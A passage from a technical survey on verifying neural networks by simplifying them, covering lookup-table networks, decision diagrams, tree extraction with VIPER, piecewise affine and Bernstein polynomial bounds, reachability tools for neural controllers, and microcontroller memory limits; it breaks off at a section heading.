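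Lookup tables make each unit more powerful. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) explains that a table with two inputs stores four bits and can represent any of the 16 two-input gates, while a table with k inputs can represent any of 2^(2ᵏ) functions. Tables also suit field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips made largely of small lookup tables with adjustable wiring.

*PixLUT* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) describes an image classifier built from lookup tables. Each neuron in the convolutional layers reads six bits, so it has only 64 possible inputs. After training, a program computes the neuron's output for all 64 and stores the results in tables. This conversion is exact, so a proof about the tables also holds for the trained model. On a chip, the classifier accepts a new image at every clock tick and classifies it in 59 nanoseconds.

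*ResoLUT* (Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues, 2026) trains four-input lookup tables to reproduce a conventional network one layer at a time. The converted network reaches 95.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 86.3% that the paper cites for the best logic network trained from scratch, which used 61 million gates. But ResoLUT passes multi-bit numbers between its layers, and each output channel in a typical layer counts up to 1,280 votes, so a SAT encoding would again have to handle large counts. The largest circuits that Kresse and colleagues verified had only 900 gates.

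The table compares speeds on FPGAs. FINN is an older design for binarised networks, and its figures come from the *PixLUT* paper. BitLogic is a two-layer lookup-table network from *BitLogic* (Bührer, Plesner and colleagues, 2026).

| Design | Images | Accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitLogic | Handwritten digits | 88.8% | 127 million |
| PixLUT | CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 204 million |
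| FINN | CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 21,900 |
| ResoLUT, compact version | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 189,000 |

PixLUT is about 1,000 times as fast as the compact ResoLUT but 15 percentage points less accurate, though the speeds are only roughly comparable because the chips differ. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, with 1,000 classes, PixLUT reaches only 11.1% accuracy.

BitLogic's speed and its energy use of 6 nanojoules per image are estimates from chip-design software. Bührer and colleagues list 319,425 nanojoules for a graphics processor, but the power and speed they give for it imply about 34,000. The FPGA would still use over 5,000 times less energy.

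### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

A SAT solver starts a new search for each question. Instead, we can convert the network once into a form that makes many questions easy to answer. One such form is a binary decision diagram, a flow chart in which each node tests one variable. Every path tests the variables in the same order, and identical parts of the chart are merged.

For the example neuron, the diagram tests x₁ and then x₂. The output is false if x₁ is false and x₂ is true, and true if x₁ is true and x₂ is false. If x₁ and x₂ have the same value, the diagram tests x₃. It needs four nodes: one for x₁, two for x₂ and one for x₃.

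To count the inputs that make the output true, a program works upwards from the end of the chart and gives each node the average of the two values below it. The x₃ node gets ½ and the two x₂ nodes get ¼ and ¾. The x₁ node gets ½, so half of the eight possible inputs make the output true. A similar diagram can describe all violations of a specification. If there are no violations, the diagram shrinks to the single answer "false".

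These calculations take time proportional to the size of the diagram. The diagram for one neuron stays small because only the running count matters, so a neuron with 100 inputs needs at most 5,050 nodes. But a neuron in the second layer depends on many first-layer neurons, each with its own count, and its diagram may need a separate node for every combination of counts. Halfway through 100 inputs, there could be up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵.

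The order of the tests also matters. For example, a function of 30 pairs of variables might be true when both variables in at least one pair are true. Its diagram needs 60 nodes if it tests the variables pair by pair, but over two billion if it tests the first variable of every pair before any of the second ones. Some functions need a huge diagram in any order, and no known method builds the diagram quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve 3-SAT quickly, because a finished diagram shows immediately whether a formula can be true.

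One way to limit the diagram's size is to compile the network for only part of its input space. For example, only 166,751 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible 100-bit inputs differ from a given input in at most three bits. A diagram compiled for these inputs is exact for them, but a different starting input needs a new diagram. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that learns such a diagram step by step, using a SAT solver to check whether it matches the network. A later method is faster because it uses the network's layered structure.

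## Can a network be turned into a decision tree or a program?

A decision tree is a flow chart like a binary decision diagram, but its tests compare numbers and its branches never merge. Each test sends the input left or right until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. In an exact conversion, the tree and the network give the same output for every input, apart from rounding. A proof about the tree then also holds for the network, with the same caveat. If the conversion is approximate, the proof covers only the tree unless a bound on the difference between their outputs extends it to the network.

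### The tree inside a ReLU network

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) becomes a decision tree with a single test, which returns x if x > 0 and −x otherwise. On [−1, 1], neither leaf returns more than 1, which proves that the network stays within the specified upper bound of 1.5.

Deeper networks work the same way, because fixing the state of every ReLU in one layer makes the inputs to the next layer affine functions of x. For the network ReLU(|x| − 0.5), the branch with x > 0 tests whether x − 0.5 is positive, and the other branch tests whether −x − 0.5 is. Each path through the tree is an activation pattern, and each leaf holds the affine function that applies there. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network is exactly equivalent to a tree of this kind.

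The difficulty is that the tree can be very large. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) describes a construction that turns a network with n neurons into a tree of depth n, which can have 2ⁿ leaves. ReLU(|x| − 0.5) has three neurons, so its tree can have up to eight leaves, but four are enough because the others are either unreachable or redundant.

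How many leaves a tree really needs depends heavily on the number of inputs. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space along a flat boundary, and n such cuts through a space with d dimensions produce at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one hidden layer of 50 neurons, this gives:

| Inputs | Most regions possible |
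|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 4 | 251,176 |
| 50 or more | about 10¹⁵ |

Further layers can multiply these numbers. A controller that reads two or four measurements may therefore have a manageable tree, but an image classifier with 784 pixels probably won't. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, note that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so a network can be far smaller than its equivalent tree.

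*Learning to Split* (2025) describes how a branch-and-bound verifier builds part of a similar tree as it splits cases. The verifier can stop exploring a branch early, whereas an exact conversion has to finish every branch that an input can reach, so converting a network to answer one question is usually wasted work. Conversion can be worthwhile when a proof has to use the same network many times, such as when a controller acts at every time step.

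### Cutting branches that no input reaches

A 2023 algorithm for neural controllers builds only the necessary branches. Before adding a test for a neuron, it solves linear programs to check whether inputs that reach this point can fall on both sides. If they can fall on only one side, the neuron is stable there and needs no test. Once every neuron is settled, the algorithm splits further only if different actions could still have the highest score.

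The method's designers tested it on two standard control problems. In MountainCar, the controller reads two numbers and rocks a car with a weak engine out of a valley. In CartPole, it reads four numbers and moves a cart to balance a pole. Every conversion took less than a minute, though the trees grew faster with network size in CartPole than in MountainCar.

The smallest MountainCar network had one hidden neuron, and its tree had three leaves. When a solver treated all time steps as a single problem, with a limit of 60,000 seconds, it could handle up to 38 steps with the network and 64 with the tree. A network with one hidden neuron is trivial to verify on its own, so most of the difficulty came from chaining the steps together. For CartPole, the solver failed beyond 10 steps with either the network or the tree. Computing the reachable states step by step worked better. With that method,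 the trees made verification up to 21 times as fast for MountainCar but at most twice as fast for CartPole.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, save more time by building only the branches that training examples reach. Their tool's running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with about 19 for an earlier exact method. By extrapolation, converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes, but would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

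Monke and colleagues call the tree exact, and it is exact on the examples used to build it, but a verifier needs it to be exact on other inputs too. If all the training examples for |x| were positive, the tree would have a single leaf, x, and no branch for negative inputs. The tool can add missing branches later, but a proof about the tree covers only the branches it has. Monke and colleagues built the tool to explain predictions, where a missing branch does less harm than in a safety proof.

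Even a network without ReLUs can be converted exactly if it has few inputs and each input has few possible values. *BehaVerify* (2026) describes a tool for checking robot control programs that use neural networks. When every input is an integer within fixed limits, the tool can run the network on every combination of inputs and store the outputs in a table. Three inputs with 20 values each need 8,000 entries, but ten such inputs would need about 10¹³.

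### VIPER

Approximate conversion avoids the growth by choosing a small tree and accepting some disagreement. The best-known method for controllers is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced. It's a form of distillation in which the student is a tree and the teacher is a network trained by reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

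1. Let the teacher control the system and record each state together with the teacher's action.
2. Draw a new training set from these records, choosing states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
3. Train a decision tree on this set with a standard algorithm.
4. Let the tree control the system, record the states it reaches, and label each with the action the teacher would have taken.
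5. Add these records to the old ones and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 matters because a tree that makes small mistakes drifts into states the teacher never visits, and it needs to learn how to recover. An older method called DAgger already did this. VIPER adds the weighting in step 2. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the reward that follows if the controller takes action a in state s and the teacher takes over afterwards, and V(s) is the reward if the teacher acts throughout.

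An example adapted from Bastani and colleagues shows why counting a student's disagreements with its teacher isn't enough to judge the student. A player starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells from −9 to 9. An exit below cell −8 is worth 30 points, and reaching cell 9 is worth 29.5. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher in nine of the ten cells it visits, but it misses the exit and scores 0. A student that always walks right disagrees with the teacher in nine of its ten cells but scores 29.5.

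Weighting each mistake by the reward it actually loses would identify the better student. VIPER's weights are cruder, because they are based on the worst possible action in each state, not the action the student takes. In Bastani and colleagues' version of the corridor, an impossible move ends the game with no reward, so every cell from −8 to 8 gets the same weight of 30. The weights help most where many states have no disastrous action. They seem to have helped in the video game Pong, where VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues also prove a limit on the reward lost by a related algorithm, but the proof doesn't extend to decision trees.

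The table shows how much performance the trees kept and what a solver then proved about them.

| Task | Tree nodes | Reward, tree / network | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 | 21 / 21 | Size of the smallest change that alters the action, at five states |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | 250 / 250 | Never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 / 200 | Pole stays up for 10 steps, with simplified physics |
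| Half-cheetah robot | 9,757 | 4,014 / 4,189 | Nothing reported |

For Pong, each robustness check on the decision tree took under three seconds. On a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the same five states and timed out after an hour at the fifth. However, this wasn't the network the tree was trained to imitate, and Reluplex dates from 2017.

The simplified Pong tree played 50 perfect games, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and missed the ball. The original network handled this position correctly, so the conversion had introduced the error. Bastani and colleagues looked at the tree, found the region where it chose badly and added one test at the top. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The proof doesn't cover the network,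 which may have losing positions that nobody has found.

Good performance also didn't guarantee stability, which requires the pole to settle upright and not just stay above a certain height. Neither the cart-pole network nor its tree was stable. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to replace the neural teacher with a conventional controller computed from the equations of motion.

### What is easy to check about a tree

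A single tree is easy to verify because its leaves cover every case. When each test compares one input with a threshold, the inputs that reach a leaf form a box. A program can check whether each box overlaps the allowed inputs and gives a forbidden answer. The time this takes is proportional to the number of leaves.

Local robustness is just as simple to check. Suppose the current input is (0.2, 0.5) and the nearest leaf with a different answer requires the first number to be above 0.3 and the second to be at most 0.1. To reach that leaf, the first number must rise by just over 0.1 and the second must fall by at least 0.4, so the answer can't change as long as both numbers move by less than 0.4.

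Adding up the outputs of many trees, as random forests and similar ensembles do, removes this advantage. The 3-SAT encoding for ReLU networks also works for ensembles, almost unchanged. A clause such as "A or B or C" becomes a tree with three tests and four leaves, which returns 1 if any of the inputs is above ½ and 0 otherwise. The sum of m such trees can reach m exactly when some assignment makes all m clauses true. The trees don't need the correction that Sälzer and Lange added for inputs between 0 and 1, because each threshold already turns a real number into true or false. Verifying an ensemble is therefore NP-complete, like verifying a ReLU network. A hundred of these small trees have 4¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 10⁶⁰, although many can't occur.

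A single tree also becomes hard to verify when it acts repeatedly. Over 38 steps, a tree with three leaves can produce up to 3³⁸ sequences of leaves, which is more than 10¹⁸. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that checking safety over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the controlled system is very simple. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide safety in every case.

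They also point out that a proof that covers only the moments when the controller acts can miss a failure, because a drone could leave its safe corridor after one such moment and return before the next. Their method encloses all positions in between, and they used it to verify several trees distilled from networks. One disadvantage of trees, compared with networks that output a continuous command, is that two almost identical states can fall on opposite sides of a test and receive very different commands, so the verifier has to follow them separately.

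Recent work has extended the proofs to many more steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) start with a box of possible states and cut it along the tree's tests, so that each piece has a single action. They compute where each piece can go in one time step, discard pieces that lie inside others with the same action, and repeat. If a piece reaches an unsafe state, they trace it back several steps and retrain the tree from there.

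On CartPole, this retraining raised the average number of steps proven safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Repeated training without the counterexamples took ten rounds to match what VESPA achieved in two. On a version of MountainCar, 53 of 60 runs turned a tree that had failed verification into one that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps. The runs aren't fully independent, because König and colleagues counted a pruned and an unpruned version of each starting tree.

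None of their CartPole trees with near-perfect rewards could be proven safe for the full 200 steps, and the proof for one reached only step 27. Loose bounds may explain some of these failures, but high reward was clearly a poor guide to whether a tree could be proven safe. König and colleagues trained their trees directly, without using a neural network as a teacher. If direct training works as well as extraction, the network is unnecessary for small control problems.

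### From networks to programs and formulas

A program can be much shorter than a tree because it can store intermediate results and repeat instructions. One way to extract a program is to define a small language, with operations such as comparisons and sums, and search it for a program that imitates the network. Designing the language is a large part of the work, and a language that is too narrow excludes good controllers. Bastani and colleagues note that the programs Verma and colleagues extracted this way in 2018 did worse than neural networks even on cart-pole.

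Symbolic regression searches for a formula instead. Given inputs and outputs of the network that computes |x|, it might return max(x, −x), which equals |x| exactly. But like any other model trained to imitate a network, a formula can match the network on every example used to find it and differ elsewhere.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next, offer another way in. MIPS, a method that Michaud and colleagues published in 2024, turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. The basic idea is easiest to see with a network that reads bits and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. Suppose its hidden state is always close to 0.02 or 0.97. Rounding gives two states, 0 and 1, and watching the network run gives four transitions:

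| State | Next bit | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the XOR gate, so the whole network reduces to replacing the state with "state XOR bit" at each step. The program is correct for sequences of any length, but the network may not be. If its hidden state rose by 0.001 at each step while reading zeros, it would pass 0.5 after about 480 steps and the network would give the wrong answer, but the extracted program would not show this fault.

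Newer methods often have a language model write the program, usually without a network to copy. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues had a language model write Python controllers for rolling hot steel and revise them using feedback from a simulator. Choosing from a small set of these programs for each job worked better than using the best single one, which stalled under some unfamiliar operating conditions. Language models are less suited to choosing the numbers in a controller, such as how strongly it reacts to an error, so *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) uses a language model for the structure and a separate optimiser to tune the numbers.

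Short programs can be hard to verify. Twenty "if" statements in a row can create 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, and if a loop has no fixed limit, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether the program is correct. A program is about as easy to check as a tree only if it has few paths and simple arithmetic on each.

### Large trees and images

Critics object that trees this large aren't readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can follow a deep VIPER tree's computations by hand, even though each decision comes with a list of the tests that led to it. Exact trees are even harder to follow, since each test may combine all the inputs. Monke and colleagues accept that their trees are hard to read and summarise them as scores for how much each input matters.

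Verification doesn't require a readable tree, because a solver can check one with 769 nodes, too many for a person to read comfortably. Readability did help with the 31-node Pong tree, where seeing the faulty rule made a one-line repair possible. Smaller trees are often available. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that smaller trees can perform as well as VIPER's. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) describes a way to shrink a controller's tree while limiting the loss in performance. The method tries replacing each test just above the leaves with a single answer, measures the effect of each replacement on a model of the system, and keeps the least harmful one if the total loss stays within a set limit. It is slow because each round takes many such checks.

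The objection about images is harder to answer. An exact tree for an image classifier can have far too many leaves, and Monke and colleagues report that their method still has trouble with image tasks. A small approximate tree that tests one pixel at a time is also a poor fit, because moving an object slightly changes many of the pixels the tree tests. VIPER's Pong tree avoided the problem by taking seven numbers as input, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which other software had extracted from the image. The proofs depend on those numbers being right, and in a car or a drone a neural network would probably extract them.

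## Can a network's curved functions be replaced by straight pieces or polynomials?

The exact conversion of a network into a tree depends on each ReLU having two straight pieces. Many networks instead use curves such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, or tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A verifier can fix which piece a ReLU is on, but splitting the input range of a tanh neuron only produces shorter curves, and some curvature remains however many times the verifier splits.

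Linear bound propagation still works, because it only needs one line above the curve and one below it. But *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bounds can be coarse when the input range is wide and the curve both rises and falls. The paper describes an extension of α,β-CROWN that splits the input ranges of curved functions at points computed in advance for a fixed library of functions. Such a library can't cover networks that learn a different curve for every unit.

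### Straight pieces and their error

Another approach replaces each curve with a piecewise affine function and a bound on the error. On x², a chord joining the points at a and a + h lies above the curve by (x − a)(a + h − x). This gap is largest in the middle, where it equals h²/4. With k chords of equal width on [0, 1], h is 1/k, so the error is at most 1/(4k²).

| Pieces per curve | Largest error | Combinations for ten curves |
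|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 0.0156 | about 1 million |
| 8 | 0.0039 | about 1 billion |

Doubling the pieces cuts the error to a quarter, but each piece adds a case for the solver. With two pieces, the curve becomes

x² = 0.5x + ReLU(x − 0.5) + ε, with −0.0625 ≤ ε ≤ 0.

Any continuous piecewise affine function of one variable is a weighted sum of ReLUs plus a constant. A verifier for ReLU networks can therefore analyse a network whose curves have been replaced by such functions, if it also accepts a bounded error variable ε for each curve. If the specification holds for every permitted ε, it also holds for the network with its original curves.

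### Networks that learn their curves

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on each connection, and its nodes only add their inputs. For example, a KAN can multiply x and y with two hidden nodes. The first computes x + y and the second computes x² + y². The output is half the square of the first minus half the second, which equals xy.

*Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos, 2025) proves that a KAN can be converted exactly into a ReLU network if all its curves are already piecewise affine. The conversion doesn't increase the number of non-zero parameters, but it can make the network very wide. For example, a layer with 16 inputs, 16 outputs and five pieces per curve becomes a layer of up to 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 ReLUs.

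The number of affine regions can also grow quickly with k, the number of pieces per curve. Su and Liu (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions*, show that the maximum grows in proportion to k^(dT) for a network with d inputs, T layers and hidden layers at least d wide. The multiplication network has two inputs and two layers, so its maximum grows in proportion to k⁴, and doubling the pieces per curve can multiply the number of regions by about 16.

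### Sharing out the pieces

Since pieces are expensive, Schwartz and colleagues give more of them to the curves that matter most. Their method has four steps:

1. **Find the best pieces for each curve.** A program samples the curve at 1,000 points and tries every possible end for the first piece. The error of each choice is the larger of the first piece's error and the best error for the rest of the curve with one piece fewer. Dynamic programming stores the answers to these smaller problems, so one run gives the smallest error for every number of pieces.
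2. **Bound the effect on the output.** If a curve's slope never exceeds Λ, an error of δ in its input becomes an error of at most Λδ + e in its output, where e is the curve's own approximation error. Repeating this through the layers limits the network's total error to a weighted sum, ΣSᵢeᵢ, where Sᵢ reflects how strongly curve i can affect the output.
3. **Divide the budget.** The program chooses the number of pieces for each curve that makes this sum as small as possible without exceeding a total. This is a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit.
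4. **Bound the output.** A MILP solver finds the largest and smallest outputs that the pieces and error variables allow.

Suppose a network computes x₁² + 8x₂² for inputs in [0, 1], and six straight pieces are available to approximate the two squares. With three pieces for each square, the error is at most 1/36 + 8/36 = 0.25. Using two pieces for the first square and four for the second lowers this bound to 1/16 + 8/64 = 0.1875.

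Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on KANs with an average of five pieces per curve. They compared it with a version that gives every curve five pieces, placed by the same dynamic programming. For seven of the 13 networks, the table shows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the output when every input is within 0.01 of zero.

| Task | Parameters | Interval arithmetic | Equal shares | Optimised shares |
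|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function | 20 | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
| Product of two numbers | 60 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| Spherical harmonic | 140 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| Heat equation | 420 | 1.852 | 1.852 | 1.814 |
| Function of 100 inputs | 1,010 | 0.260 | 0.259 | 0.235 |
| Knee angle from prosthetic sensors | 3,616 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| Weather forecast | 22,272 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |

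Optimised shares gave bounds that were up to 31% narrower on ten of the 13 networks, and wider bounds on two. The weighted sum in step 2 is a worst case that ignores cancellation, so minimising it doesn't always give the narrowest bounds. With equal shares, the MILP solver did no better than interval arithmetic on seven networks.

Even the better bounds are loose. The product of two numbers within 0.01 of zero varies by only 0.0002, so if the network has learned to multiply reasonably well, nearly all of the bounds' 0.964 width is approximation error. Allowing inputs up to 0.1 from zero increases the width only to 1.031. The method fits the pieces once for the network's whole input range, so their errors don't shrink when a question covers only a tiny part of that range.

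The optimisation doesn't consistently make the MILP faster to solve, because the total number of pieces is the same with or without it. On the smallest networks, computing the pieces took longer than solving the MILP, so the extra work isn't worthwhile for a single question. On the three largest networks in the comparison, computing the pieces took a negligible share of the time. The pieces can also be reused for any number of later questions about the same network. For a network with 53,248 parameters, the MILPs exceeded the 1,000-second limit at all but the smallest budgets.

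The bounds are also not quite proven, because step 1 measures the error only at the sampled points and the experiments left out the correction for the error between them. Schwartz and colleagues found the difference negligible in the cases they examined by hand. Their formula for the correction would add as much as 0.004 for x² with four pieces, about a quarter of the error itself, though the true difference is far smaller.

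If every curve in a KAN only rises, the network's output range can be found without replacing the curves. The smallest and largest outputs over a box of inputs occur at two opposite corners, so running the network once at each corner gives the exact range. But such a network can only represent functions that never fall as an input rises.

### Polynomials in Bernstein form

A single polynomial can approximate a smooth curve, but its range is harder to find than a straight line's. For x² − x on [0, 1], interval arithmetic adds the ranges of x² and −x, which are [0, 1] and [−1, 0], and gets [−1, 1], while the true range is [−0.25, 0].

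Writing the polynomial in Bernstein form gives better bounds. On [0, 1], a polynomial of degree n becomes

q(x) = Σₖ cₖ bₖ(x), with bₖ(x) = C(n,k) xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to n.

The functions bₖ are never negative on this range and always add up to 1, so q(x) is a weighted average of the coefficients cₖ and lies between the smallest and largest of them. Since x² − x equals −0.5 × 2x(1 − x), its coefficients are 0, −0.5 and 0, so its values on this range lie within [−0.5, 0].

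Splitting the interval in half tightens these bounds, and repeated averaging gives the new coefficients. Averaging each pair of neighbours in 0, −0.5, 0 gives −0.25 and −0.25, and averaging those two gives −0.25. The coefficients are then 0, −0.25, −0.25 on the left half and −0.25, −0.25, 0 on the right half. Both halves give the exact range, [−0.25, 0].

*DeepBern-Nets* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2024) builds networks around this property by giving each neuron a Bernstein polynomial with learned coefficients instead of a ReLU. The polynomial's form depends on the neuron's input range, so training must track that range, which adds 0.2 to 5 times the normal training time. To check local robustness, the verifier computes each neuron's coefficients for the smaller range around the test input, then passes the resulting bounds to the next layer.

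On adversarially trained classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, these bounds proved many images robust, while ordinary interval arithmetic failed on every network. The comparison used only Bernstein networks, so it doesn't show that they are easier to verify than ReLU networks checked with a stronger verifier. Khedr and Shoukry report that certified training gave results comparable to those of other methods.

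They also argue that Bernstein polynomials avoid the extreme gradients that make other polynomial networks hard to train. They claim that the slope is at most 2n times the largest absolute coefficient. As stated, this is true only if the input range is at least 1 wide. For example, a straight line that rises from −1 to 1 over a range of width 0.1 has a slope of 20, but the claimed limit is 2.

Bernstein polynomials can also help with existing networks. *BERN-NN* (2022) describes a tool that approximates each ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial and processes networks of over 1,000 neurons in less than two minutes. *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes a compiler that uses Bernstein networks to compress larger ones for small devices. Some polynomial networks don't allow the same shortcuts. Branch and bound for ReLU networks doesn't carry over directly to those studied in *Sound and Complete Verification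 of Polynomial Networks*, so Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) had to devise a new bounding method.

The same bounds can show which inputs lead to a given output. For x² − x on [0, 1], the output is at most −0.2 when x is between about 0.28 and 0.72. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) encloses such a set from inside and outside. It computes affine lower and upper bounds on the output for each region of the input space. An input certainly belongs to the set if the upper bound there is at most −0.2, and cannot belong if the lower bound is above −0.2. The tool splits regions that remain undecided. Splitting several neurons at once could create many new regions, such as 3⁵ = 243 for five neurons, so the tool splits off a narrow central range for the chosen neurons, which gives at most 11.

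Albool and Shoukry applied this to Bernstein networks that stand in for a simulated half-cheetah robot with its controller and for a classifier based on TinyBERT, a small language model. The guarantees cover only the stand-ins, and they tested experimentally how closely the stand-ins match the originals.

### When the network steers a physical system

A network that controls a vehicle typically reads the vehicle's state at regular intervals, perhaps every 0.1 seconds, and holds its command constant in between. The vehicle moves according to differential equations. To prove that the vehicle stays safe, a verifier has to enclose every state the vehicle can reach, using the enclosure from one step as the start of the next.

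Errors can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose a controller reads a position x between −1 and 1 and moves the vehicle by −x/2. The new position is x/2, so the range halves at every step. Interval arithmetic treats the position and the move as unrelated and adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5], which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

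A Taylor model avoids this by describing the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. In the example, the polynomial after ten steps is x/1,024, with no error. Curved functions add some error. A pendulum's equations contain the sine of its angle x, and for angles up to 0.5 radians, sin x equals x − x³/6 to within 0.0003.

Verisig, a 2019 tool, turns the controller's curved functions into differential equations. The function y(t) = tanh(zt) starts at 0, changes at the rate z(1 − y²) and reaches tanh(z) at t = 1. A tanh network therefore becomes part of a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden switches. Existing tools for such systems can then analyse the controller and the vehicle together. Schwartz and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to do this for arbitrary learned curves. POLAR, a later tool, passes Taylor models through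 the network, replacing each activation function with a polynomial and an error interval.

Neither tool took part in the 2026 ARCH competition for neural controllers, which compared four tools on 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). CORA encloses the reachable states in polynomial zonotopes, sets with curved boundaries. CROWN-Reach combines α,β-CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models of the physical system. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the physics, but encloses the network's outputs in ordinary zonotopes, which have flat sides.

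| System | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not settled |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Not settled | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Not settled |
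| Spacecraft docking | Not settled | No result | Not settled |

Here too, training greatly affected how hard the networks were to verify. The two navigation networks have the same layers, but CORA was about 180 times as fast on the robust one, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 640 boxes for the standard network, compared with 25 for the robust one.

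Some proofs cover only a small part of the intended starting region. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after shrinking the range of each of the six uncertain starting values to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's proof for CartPole covers 2.6% of the starting region's volume. Spacecraft docking remained unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear specification.

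Simplifying the system around the network can also change the verification result. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at intervals. Under this model, the controller for a single pendulum violates its specification, although the other three tools proved that it meets the specification when it issues commands at intervals.

In an aircraft benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each piece of advice, and the specification requires safety for every choice. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked only two fixed strategies. For one initial climb rate, they proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. But they found a violation when the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, so the full specification does not hold.

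None of the controllers had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and the tools settled almost the same questions as in 2025. Verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation, but in CartPole the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the verifier must track errors through 500 steps.

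## What does simplification save on a small device, and what does it lose?

Engineers usually simplify a network because the original doesn't fit on the hardware, and easier verification is at best a side benefit. Space is tightest on a microcontroller, a complete computer on one cheap chip, like those in thermostats and motor controllers.

### What fits on a microcontroller

A microcontroller has two kinds of memory. Flash storage keeps its contents without power and holds the program and the network's weights. Working memory holds the values that the network computes as it runs. Le, Le and Vo (2026), in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*, compare a typical chip with larger machines:

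| Device | Working memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (data centre) | 16 GB | Terabytes or more |
| iPhone 11 | 4 GB | 64 GB or more |
| STM32F746 microcontroller | 320 kB | 1 MB |

MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones, needs 1.7 MB of working memory and 3.4 MB of storage even with 8-bit numbers. That is about five times the chip's working memory and three times its storage.

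Working memory is often the harder limit to meet, and compressing the weights does little to reduce how much a network needs. A layer that outputs 16 channels of 88 × 88 values needs 124 kB to hold them at 8 bits each, regardless of how many weights it has. Halving the height and width of the input image cuts this to 31 kB, so designers of small networks often start by shrinking the image.

Energy is scarce too, because many of these devices run on batteries. Some chips also have no floating-point unit, so they need a software routine to multiply two real numbers. Others have one, such as the nRF52840 in *Design-Time Optimization of Deep Neural Networks for Intermittent Learning on Microcontrollers* (2026), which runs at 64 MHz with 256 kB of working memory. Integers still help on such chips, because one instruction can process several small integers at once. Le and colleagues cite a library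 of integer routines that uses these instructions and runs up to 4.6 times as fast as plain code.

### Storage for 100,000 weights

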